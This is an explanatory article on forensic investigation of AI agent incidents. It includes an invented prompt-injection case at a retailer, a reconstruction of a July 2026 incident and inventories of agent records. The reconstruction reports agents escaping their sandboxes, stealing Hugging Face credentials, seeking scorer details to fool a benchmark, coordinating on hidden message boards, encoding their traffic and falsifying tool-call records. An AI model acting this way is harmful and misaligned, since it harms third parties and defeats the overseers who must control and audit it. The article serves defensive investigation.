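# Digital forensics for AI agent incidents

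## What does digital forensics do, and what is an AI agent incident?

Digital forensics recovers and interprets evidence from computers, networks and the records they keep. Police forces use it to investigate crimes, and companies use it to investigate break-ins, breaches of internal rules and malfunctions. AI agents are a new subject for these investigations. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action and receiving its result. When an agent deletes data, leaks it or attacks another system, someone has to establish what happened from the records that remain.

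In this invented example, an online retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' support tickets. An outside provider owns the model and runs it on its own machines. The retailer runs the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, carries out its requests and keeps its records. The agent fixes customers' accounts using a service account (a login meant for software) that can read, change and delete customer records. At 14:02 on a Tuesday, the agent opens a ticket from a customer who has three accounts and wants the old ones removed. Below the complaint, the customer has pasted text that reads like an internal notice about removing accounts idle for more than a year. At 14:03, the agent deletes 4,100 customer records. It then replies that the duplicate accounts are gone and closes the ticket. Nobody notices the deletions until 15:10, when someone in sales can't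 find a client.

Whether the loss of the records counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) uses the security engineer's definition, an event that breaches a system's security policy. It is hard to say who breached anything here, since nobody stole a password and the service account was authorized to delete records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a wider definition, an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, and the loss of the records clearly qualifies.

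The wider definition suits an investigation better because investigators have to find out, among other things, whether there was an attacker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list "benign but harmful behavior" as a possible cause, meaning that a model works as it should and does damage without any attack. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, add a case that is harder to classify, in which an agent faithfully carries out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. In their view, whether that is a security incident depends on the threat model, which is an organisation's assumptions about who might attack it and how.

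### The stages of an investigation

Most accounts of the forensic process contain the same steps but divide them differently. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), from the US standards institute NIST, lists four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Splitting collection into identification, preservation and acquisition gives six stages.

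Identifying evidence means listing every place where it might be. This comes first because investigators can't save records they haven't thought of, and because some of the places belong to other people. Kent and colleagues give the example of an internet service provider, whose records typically take a court order to obtain. In the retailer's case, the list includes the ticket system, the harness, the database and the machine the harness runs on. It also includes the model provider, which is now in roughly the same position as the internet provider in 2006. The investigator hopes to find artifacts in these places. An artifact is any file, log entry or memory content that carries evidence of past activity, such as the ticket or the database's log entry for the deletion.

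Preservation keeps the artifacts from changing or disappearing before anyone copies them. Restoring the customer table from last night's backup or restarting the agent can destroy evidence, though the retailer will want to do both immediately. Brezinski and Killalea advise against any shutdown until collection is complete. For the retailer, that means pausing the agent, turning off automatic log deletion and asking the provider to keep the data it has.

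Acquisition is the copying of evidence. Investigators first copy the evidence likely to disappear soonest, following what is called the order of volatility. On an ordinary computer, Brezinski and Killalea start with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and running processes, temporary files, the disk, and finally archival media. For an agent, investigators copy any text the harness still holds in memory before the files it has already saved. They then compute a hash of the original and of the copy and check that the two match. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes at all. Investigators do later work on a copy, since merely analysing files can alter their access times.

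From here on, the evidence needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held it, when, and what they did to it. Brezinski and Killalea say this should include how each handover took place, with shipping numbers. Investigators keep this history so they can answer accusations of tampering or carelessness, which may come years later.

A wider requirement is forensic soundness. Evidence is sound if it keeps its meaning through collection and analysis, and if the process is documented so that someone else can check it. If an engineer pastes half the agent's session into a chat message, every word may be accurate, but the evidence is still unsound because nobody can show afterwards where the text came from or what the engineer left out.

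Examination narrows the collected data to what is relevant. Kent and colleagues imagine a firewall log with millions of records for one day, only five of which matter. The retailer's harness may have run thousands of sessions that Tuesday, and the investigator is looking for the one that ends in a deletion.

Analysts piece together the surviving evidence, largely by putting it in chronological order. A super-timeline is one chronological list of events merged from many kinds of records. In *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline*, Guðjónsson (2010) built a tool for making them because file timestamps mislead on their own. A virus scan can refresh the last-access times across a disk, and the last-write time of a busy log means little, though the dated entries inside it can matter a great deal. The current tool, Plaso, builds super-timelines by default. Kent and colleagues treat "no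 conclusion can yet be drawn" as a proper result of analysis.

Investigators write the report because managers, regulators and sometimes a court have to act on the findings. When two explanations fit the evidence, Kent and colleagues want the report to include both, along with the attempts to prove or disprove each, a requirement that matters a lot in agent cases.

### The agent loop and its records

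Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern. With the support agent in its place, the loop runs like this:

1. The harness assembles the context window, the text the model can read at one call. It holds the retailer's standing instructions, the list of available tools, the conversation so far and any documents or results the agent has fetched.
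2. The harness sends this material to the provider, whose server arranges it into the final prompt. In OpenAI's interface the server fixes the order of the opening items and controls the system message, the highest-ranking instruction of all.
3. The model emits either a closing message or a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a command, query or other action.
4. The harness runs the tool call, here with the service account's credentials, and the database sends back a result.
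5. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

The support agent went through its loop three times, first to open the ticket, then to search the accounts, and finally to delete, before writing its closing message. Real sessions run much longer; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to describe an agent incident as a trajectory rather than a single input and output, because the damaging step may depend on something the agent read forty steps earlier.

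The model keeps no record of any of this. It takes in text and produces text, and the software around it records everything an investigator reads afterwards.

| Component | What it writes | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Ticket text, edits and times | The complaint and the pasted notice |
| Harness | Session transcript and runtime logs | Messages, tool calls, and results as the harness received them |
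| Model provider | Requests and responses, if it retains them | The prompt as sent and the output as generated |
| Database | Audit log, if someone has switched it on | Account, command, time and number of rows deleted |
| Sandbox or host machine | Records of processes, files and network connections | Anything the agent ran outside the database |

The session transcript is usually the richest of these. It is the harness's stored record of the messages, tool calls and results in one session. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by imaging the disk after each action and comparing successive images. They found that its transcripts pair every tool call with its result through a shared identifier. The same identifier appears in separate runtime logs, so an investigator can check one record against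 the other. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests tampering. But OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so restarting it two days after an incident would make this check impossible.

Two features of the loop make transcripts harder to interpret. When the context window fills up, many harnesses replace earlier context with a summary, a process called compaction, so text at the top of a transcript may no longer have been in the model's context when it acted. The harness also often receives the model's reasoning only in reduced form. For example, Codex receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that only the provider's server can decrypt.

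AI agent incidents differ from conventional intrusions in four ways. First, the agent's decisions are probabilistic, so the same ticket might lead to a deletion on one run and a clarifying question on the next. Second, instructions and data reach the model in one text, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Third, the agent acts with valid credentials, so its deletion looks like any other authorised deletion in the database log. Finally, a provider holds much of the evidence on machines that the victim cannot search or copy.

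### Three questions to keep apart

Gruber and Hilgert see the central problem as distinguishing what the agent did from what the user requested, knew or intended. It helps to split this into three questions. What did the agent do? What had people asked it to do, and what had it read before it acted? Why did it act as it did? Investigators tend to conflate these questions, and the available records provide much better evidence for some than for others.

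The best evidence for what the agent did comes from the system it acted on. If the retailer's database kept an audit log, the log can show which rows were deleted, when, and under which account. The transcript is a good second source, but it records results only as the harness received them, and a command can time out on the harness's side and still finish in the database. The agent's closing message, which described a tidy removal of duplicates, is the weakest source.

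Investigators need both the database log and the agent's record of tool calls to attribute an action. Suppose the agent shares a service account with a nightly clean-up script, and some data is deleted. The database log alone doesn't show which of them deleted it, so the investigator has to match the deletion to a tool call by its time and the exact wording of the command. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the identity behind each tool call for much the same reason, since an incident may result from an agent working with the wrong person's permissions.

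An investigator can mostly recover what people had asked and what the agent had read. The ticket system has the ticket, the retailer has its standing instructions, and the transcript shows the order in which things arrived. However, Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store the context window at each call. An investigator has to rebuild it from the transcript, memory files and configuration, any of which may have changed since. Unless the harness or the provider logged the full request, the rebuilt context is a close approximation. It also helps to ask what the humans saw. The customer received one friendly message, and the retailer's staff may have seen nothing until 15:10.

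No single record is enough to establish why an incident happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, in how developers trained and built the agent; contextual factors, in its task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, in how the agent handled these. They use the last term for observable failures and make no claim about a human-like mind. Much of the search for causes is ordinary detective work. Configuration files can show that the service account had far more power than a support desk needs, and that no human had to approve a mass deletion. Those findings are solid and may be enough to prevent a repeat.

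Investigators cannot be certain how the model itself handled the ticket. Ezell and colleagues list reasoning traces among the few records that bear on this, but warn that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced its action. They give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. They could not tell from the public record whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had identified them and complied anyway.

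The retailer's investigator faces the same kind of choice. The transcript shows that the pasted notice was in the agent's context before the deletion, but not that the notice caused it. The agent might equally have ignored the notice and misread "the old ones" in the complaint as every old account in the shop. The wording of the delete command can help distinguish these explanations. If the command selects accounts idle for more than a year, it matches the condition in the notice, and the misreading becomes much less likely. If it selects everything opened before a certain date, the misreading becomes more likely. Even a match with the notice wouldn't show whether the model took the notice as an order or as a fact about the retailer's policy that it then applied on its own initiative, because the command would look the same in both cases.

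## How was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 reconstructed?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents taking the test escaped their isolated environments, and between 11 and 13 July they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and opened five datasets that appear to relate to the test. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

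OpenAI and Hugging Face both investigated, and OpenAI gave an outside team access. A fourth group later worked from traces the agents had left on public websites. Each group had records that others lacked, which explains some of the differences between their accounts.

### Hugging Face's logs

A victim usually has only its own logs of an intrusion, but Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' logs while working to stop this one. They came from a sandbox (the container or virtual machine in which an agent's commands run) that a third party had rented from the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken over this sandbox and had been running commands from it.

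Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is based mainly on those logs. According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The investigators mapped them to shell commands and then matched them with records from Hugging Face's servers.

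The matching matters because the agents had administrator rights on the rented sandbox and could have changed its logs. Hugging Face's records corroborate the actions that appear in both sources, but actions that never touched Hugging Face, including much of the first day's activity, are supported only by the sandbox logs.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the technology company noze, gives the number of recovered actions for each day, which ranges from a low of 1,130 on 13 July to a high of 7,677 on 11 July. The daily counts add up to 17,613, the same total as on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a web page that replays the attack. Nobody knows how many actions the agents took in all.

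The logs were also hard to read. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a plain search turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually found, noze reports. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. If they had stopped after the plain search, the credentials they missed might have stayed valid.

Some of the most useful findings ruled out possible harms. Hugging Face used network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines, to show that the agents had not copied data in bulk from an internal database they had read. It also compared its published software packages with their expected hashes and found no changes.

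### How two investigations became one

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity and permission activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face.

The link between the two companies' investigations emerged on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of an internal OpenAI server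 and the same storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail of the incident is that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this exchange.

Some of the matches are stronger evidence than others. Two unrelated intruders can steal the same credential, particularly if it was exposed on the internet, and OpenAI itself treats the matching credentials as showing only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The matching hostname is much harder to explain as a coincidence, because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment. The storage account links both sets of evidence to one staging area. Together, the matches are unlikely to be coincidental.

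Four days earlier, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had still listed the model behind the attack as unknown. The investigators could tell from the pattern of activity that the attacker was an autonomous agent, and could guess that it ran on a harness built for security research, but they could not identify its owner. Doing so required comparing records held by two companies, which happened because one of them made a courtesy call.

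### The outside team and its completeness test

OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 session transcripts and a copy of 1.2 million entries from a message board, which agents that should have been working alone had improvised inside an internal software repository. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries yielded roughly 6,000 files and some 63,000 messages.

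The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, which outside investigators rarely get. It changed the account of why the attack happened. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out days earlier how to produce the answers. The agents were mainly looking for information from Hugging Face about the scorer, the software that marks the test, so that they could fool it. A model's stated reasoning can be misleading, but the agents' messages to one another also supported this explanation.

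The reported number of attackers also changed. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", a natural reading of logs from one shared sandbox. Wijk and colleagues had a transcript for each agent and counted about 700 that took part.

These findings depend on the set of transcripts, and the first set was poor. OpenAI had selected it by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, which could miss activity that investigators didn't already know about. On the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts and tried to trace 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to the agents that wrote them. They traced three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then tried around 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

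OpenAI then ran a simpler and wider search, for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. It produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. On the third visit Wijk and colleagues tested the enlarged set like this:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted on the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, they had an AI model search every transcript for the action that wrote it. If the first search failed, the model tried other methods.
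3. They sorted the results by whether the search had found the action itself, only the agent responsible, or neither.

The search found the action that wrote each of 93 messages. It linked six more to an agent in the dataset but did not find the action that wrote them. One message had no identifiable author.

Of the 100 messages, 99 came from agents in the dataset, so the team estimated that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Only 93 of the messages had a surviving record of being written, so the team estimated that the dataset captured a bit over 90% of the activity. The second figure is lower because agents in the dataset can have incomplete transcripts.

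The six messages in between show why the transcripts have gaps. Three were sent after the agent's transcript broke off. Two were sent during periods lost to a container reset, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and erased both the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that period. The board kept the messages. The same agent sent both, and its later reasoning shows it finding posts it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, the team estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which is consistent with the sample.

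In a sample of only 100, a count of 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and a count of 99 with about 95% or more. These ranges are narrow enough to show that the third dataset was far better than the second, but a claim that depends on the last few per cent would need a bigger sample.

The test also can't detect messages that an agent deleted before anyone copied the board, or messages sent by another route, because it draws only from the board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the repository. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also passed files through outside services, though they judged this a small minority.

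A large store of related evidence turned up elsewhere in September. The founders of a startup called Parse had learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product, and they went looking for traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they and several collaborators scanned millions of addresses on a public link-shortening service. Some of these held pieces of code, each with a pointer to the next piece. The group reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads, which had been publicly accessible for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence and called it a duplicate. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of addresses.

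People with no access to Hugging Face's systems found matching evidence, which supports the company's account of the attack but raises doubts about how thoroughly the investigators had identified the evidence. The links contained working credentials until Hugging Face revoked them, and the service could have deleted all the links at any time.

### Gaps that remained

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it by 19 July, so they could have edited or deleted entries before then. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. However, they had no transcripts from after 13 July. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have avoided the problem, but OpenAI did not yet know that there was a board to copy.

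About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call records, though every case the team found was a small and obvious test. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. There was so much text that the team used AI models to read most of it.

Other gaps came from the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later, so the team could describe only the final week in detail. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The inquiry also did not cover how training had produced such behaviour.

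Some questions about that week also stayed open. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know. Checking a server log can often settle this kind of question in minutes, but the team couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for datasets one at a time.

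### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

OpenAI had two earlier chances to look closely at its agents. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the repository down, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

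OpenAI's response on 5 July was close to textbook: it took the repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The following day it switched to a fresh copy of the repository with no messages on it. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch and no board messages from the ten days before it. The older messages may well survive in the preserved storage. But preserving evidence helps only if someone examines it in time, and OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the board's significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared a day later.

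The response on 20 July was more drastic. In the first hours, responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI also wiped the compromised machines, reinstalled their software, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face had already rebuilt its own compromised machines by 16 July. Wiping a machine removes the intruder, but it also destroys any evidence in the machine's memory and on its disk unless someone copies it first.

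The decision to wipe them is hard to fault, because the agents still had administrator access and were creating new accounts. The old advice to finish collecting evidence before shutting anything down suits an intruder who has left or whom investigators can safely watch. OpenAI did manage to collect evidence first in one place, the outside storage account, where it used a controlled process to preserve the files, including the Hugging Face credentials, before removing them.

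OpenAI also locked down the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all use of the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack had run on it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could test, for example, whether the same agents would have behaved differently on a task they could solve. Unlike the evidence on the wiped machines, the model still exists, encrypted and in restricted storage, so someone could run such experiments later if OpenAI allowed it.

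### How independent was the inquiry?

When Hugging Face published its timeline in July, noze objected that it was the victim's own account and that no outside party had confirmed it. OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, is also a company's account of its own incident. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The METR and Redwood report, published the same day, is the nearest thing to an outside account based on internal records.

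The outside team's independence is open to question because OpenAI commissioned the work, chose the dates and supplied all the data. OpenAI and the team agreed on the seven questions in advance, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, and OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes the narrow dates and lists what OpenAI left out of its own report, including the prompt it gave the agents, any code and the actual messages between agents.

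Wijk and colleagues disclose most of these terms. They took no payment, and say that accepting free credits is METR's standard policy. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They describe the company as forthcoming. Nine of its researchers answered questions, and it supplied more data when asked. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

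The completeness test is the best evidence in the inquiry's favour. It showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the activity, and OpenAI then confirmed the result and handed over the rest. If OpenAI had held back a large batch in the final round, more of the 100 messages would have had no author in the transcripts. But the board also came from OpenAI, so the test would not reveal something missing from both. Checking for that requires records OpenAI never controlled, such as Hugging Face's 17,613 logged actions and the Parse group's 80,000 payloads. Any action in those records that matched no agent in the transcripts would point to a gap.

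## What records does an agent leave, and which vanish first?

The July 2026 investigators relied on session transcripts, but container resets had already erased parts of them. An investigator who knows beforehand which records an agent leaves and how long each lasts can copy the short-lived ones before they disappear. Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw is a detailed inventory of what one agent leaves on disk.

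### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser, send email and carry out scheduled jobs with nobody present. Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a Debian Linux virtual machine and mapped its records like this:

1. They read the source code to find out where the program might store data.
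2. They imaged the disk before installing OpenClaw.
3. They performed one action, such as sending a voice message or having the agent start a subagent (a helper that takes on part of a task), and imaged the disk again.
4. They compared the two images, listing every file that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed, and filtered out the operating system's background activity.
5. They opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had sent.

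They repeated the last three steps for each action. Because they knew what they had done between any two images, they could tie each file to the action that produced it. In a real incident, an investigator can use the resulting map to work back from a file to the action.

Nearly all the records are in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort them into five categories, which they call planes:

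| Plane | What the investigator wants to know | Main records in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at its choices | Reasoning text or summaries in the transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was for and what it could do | Main configuration file and its backups, instruction files, provider credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had accumulated | Daily memory notes, a curated memory file, a user profile, a search index |
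| Communication and input/output | Who contacted it, by which channel, and what they could see | Messages in the transcripts, channel settings, files that users sent |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls and results, job schedules and run histories, subagent records |

The transcripts belong to several planes. For a shell command, they can include the command, its output, how long it ran and whether it succeeded. They also help with the knowledge plane because they keep the text that the agent reads or edits in its own memory files. An investigator can often use this text to recover an earlier version of a file, but this method misses any change that a person made in an ordinary text editor.

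Some of these records are easy to misread. When the main agent starts a subagent, the instructions it writes appear in the subagent's transcript as messages from a user. Someone who opened only that file could blame a person for the main agent's request. The transcripts can also contain reasoning and tool calls that the user didn't see, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final text. A scheduled job can run in its own session, so the main transcript may not record it.

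### What the study could not recover

The largest gap is the context window, which OpenClaw never stores. Gruber and Hilgert found a partial substitute in the session index, which lists the memory and instruction files that OpenClaw inserted and the number of characters from each. But this list was sometimes missing, and it may describe only the latest state of the session.

The agent's abilities at a given moment are nearly as hard to establish. The clearest evidence is the list of available tools that OpenClaw writes to its runtime logs when a run starts. The list does not name the session, so an investigator has to match it to a session by time. These logs are among the first files OpenClaw deletes.

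The same request did not always leave the same traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who checks only the job schedule could wrongly conclude that nobody asked for one. Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts, which ordinary code produces, were the same on every run.

Gruber and Hilgert left memory and network traffic out of the study and did not test how the evidence ages. They examined only one version of a program that changes quickly, so an investigator with a newer version should check the map before relying on it.

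### How much depends on the software

Other software leaves far fewer records. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran three small tasks on a Windows virtual machine, each with two agents exchanging messages. They captured the network traffic and took a snapshot of memory and disk straight afterwards. The disk showed when AutoGen was installed. The traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the contents. The model's replies were only in memory, and not for every task. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its logging function, so a run could finish without saving its conversation anywhere.

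Gruber and Hilgert compared their planes with Walker and colleagues' study and found no evidence from AutoGen under reasoning or actions. They attribute this partly to the missing logs and partly to Walker and colleagues not looking for such evidence, and they take the second reason as an argument for a checklist. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison is a weak test of the planes. The categories are broad enough to hold almost any record, and the only other system compared was the ChatGPT mobile app, which is not an agent.

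The model may also run on the suspect's or victim's own machine. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested three programs for running models locally by sending each the same ten prompts, shutting the machine down normally and searching the disk:

- LM Studio, a desktop application, had kept every prompt and every response.
- Ollama had kept every prompt typed at its command line, but its history file held no responses and no prompts from other software.
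- llama.cpp, a bare command-line tool, had kept nothing itself. The system's command history preserved prompts that were part of the launch command, but prompts typed in interactive mode were all lost.

The Ollama result matters most for agents because a harness normally reaches a local model through its API rather than the command line. An investigator could therefore find an empty history file on a machine where an agent had made thousands of calls. LM Studio keeps a separate store of API calls, which is easy to overlook because the chat window doesn't show it.

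Memory may hold records that the disk does not. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined a local model server just after it had replied and found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt still in its memory. The paper treats this as a privacy failure, but for an investigator it is a reason to capture memory before anyone closes the program.

### An order of volatility for agents

In RFC 3227, Brezinski and Killalea rank the evidence on an ordinary computer by how quickly it disappears, from processor registers to archival media, with logs held on other machines coming after the disk. They offer this order as an example and expect investigators to work out one for each system. The order mostly depends on the storage medium, since memory loses its contents when the power goes and a disk doesn't. With an agent, which files the software deletes matters as much as the medium, so two files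 on the same disk can have very different lifetimes if the harness deletes one and keeps the other.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted the order to AI systems in nine layers, from the memory of the chips that run the model down to the data that trained it. The layers that vanish fastest often survive only if someone was already recording them. The most durable layers, such as the model's weights and training data, usually stay with the provider, so the victim of an incident tends to have good access only to the middle layers.

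The table below focuses on that middle part. The OpenClaw lifetimes come from Gruber and Hilgert, and the others are rough estimates based on how such software usually works.

| Evidence | Typical lifetime | How to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's inference state | Often less than one request | Only the provider can |
| Context assembled for each call | One call; OpenClaw never stores it | Log full requests in advance, or search harness memory |
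| Harness memory | Until the process exits or reuses the space | Memory checkpoint or virtual machine snapshot |
| Sandbox processes and connections | Seconds to hours; none outlive the sandbox | Freeze the sandbox, then checkpoint it |
| Sandbox files | Until the platform resets or deletes the sandbox | Copy the frozen sandbox's disk |
| Subagent records | OpenClaw may remove them on completion, or sweep them 60 minutes after creation | Copy before other files |
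| Runtime logs | 24 hours in OpenClaw | Copy before any restart |
| Memory files | Until the agent or a person next edits them | Copy once the agent has halted |
| Transcripts | Until someone deletes them; OpenClaw only renames them | Copy, including renamed files |
| Configuration backups | Outlast later changes to the configuration | Copy all of them, with their dates |

The inference state in the first row includes the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server needn't reprocess the whole prompt for each new word. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), the cache's entries correspond one by one to the pieces of the prompt, so anyone with the cache and the model's weights might reconstruct the text. Some services move the cache to persistent storage, where it could last much longer than the table suggests, but customers can't access it.

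In *FALC*, a catalogue of the artifacts that AI systems produce, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators probably need no new methods of acquisition, because AI systems are computer programs and leave artifacts in the same places as other programs. That fits most of the table, but not the chips' memory, where Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery "largely aspirational". Staeves and colleagues also point to the provider's usage and billing logs, which investigators may forget. These logs won't contain the prompt, but they may show that a call took place when no other record does.

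OpenClaw deletes old logs when it restarts and when its logging settings change, so an engineer who turns on more detailed logging to see what the agent is doing could delete them. It keeps the logs in the system's temporary directory, which many Linux machines clear when they reboot. Deleted transcripts are safer because the files stay on disk. OpenClaw adds the time of deletion to the file's name as a suffix and drops the session from its index, so a search that starts from the index will miss the file, but a listing of the folder will show it.

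Suppose the retailer's harness had OpenClaw's default settings and the agent had started a subagent at 14:02. The subagent's registry entry would have been due for removal at 15:02, eight minutes before anyone noticed the missing customers. The subagent's transcript would probably still be on disk, but the investigator would have lost a simple list of which subagents had run, when, and for what task.

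### What compaction destroys

Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary, which can destroy evidence while the agent is working normally. OpenClaw adds an entry to the transcript at the point where compaction happened. If a harness also overwrites the earlier messages in the transcript, only the summary remains.

A summary can lose an instruction's exact wording, the conditions attached to it, and its source. Suppose the retailer's agent had handled a long ticket, and compaction had reduced the pasted notice to "accounts idle for more than a year should be removed". That might summarize the notice accurately, but it would not show that a customer had pasted the notice into a complaint. An investigator with only the summary could mistake it for the retailer's own policy, and the model could have made the same mistake.

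For this reason, an investigator should find the last compaction before the harmful action. The model probably saw everything after that point word for word, but it saw earlier text only through the summary, unless the agent reread the original. Harness memory may still hold the older text for a while, which is another reason to capture that memory early.

### The first hour

The following procedure assumes that the investigator controls the machine running the harness and that the damage has stopped for the moment.

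1. Halt new model calls. Suspend the harness's process, which stops it in place and leaves its memory intact. Suspend any subagents and scheduled jobs that run in processes of their own.
2. Freeze the sandbox. Pause its processes without shutting the container down, and turn off any rule that deletes idle or unresponsive containers.
3. Checkpoint the memory of the harness and the sandbox, which may be in separate containers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a running program's state.
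4. Copy the files in the order of the table, starting with subagent records and runtime logs, then memory files, transcripts and configuration backups. Hash each copy.
5. Record the versions of the harness and the model, the model's reasoning setting, and the tools and standing instructions in force.

Meanwhile, one person should ask the provider to keep its data, and another should take notes. Brezinski and Killalea recommend recording how far the system clock is from the correct time and what the people present saw and did. They also advise completing collection before analysing anything, which is hard when managers are asking what happened.

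If the harness runs in a virtual machine, a snapshot can combine the first three steps by capturing memory and disk together from outside the system, as Walker and colleagues did. Investigators then also avoid running collection tools on the affected machine. Brezinski and Killalea warn against trusting the programs installed there.

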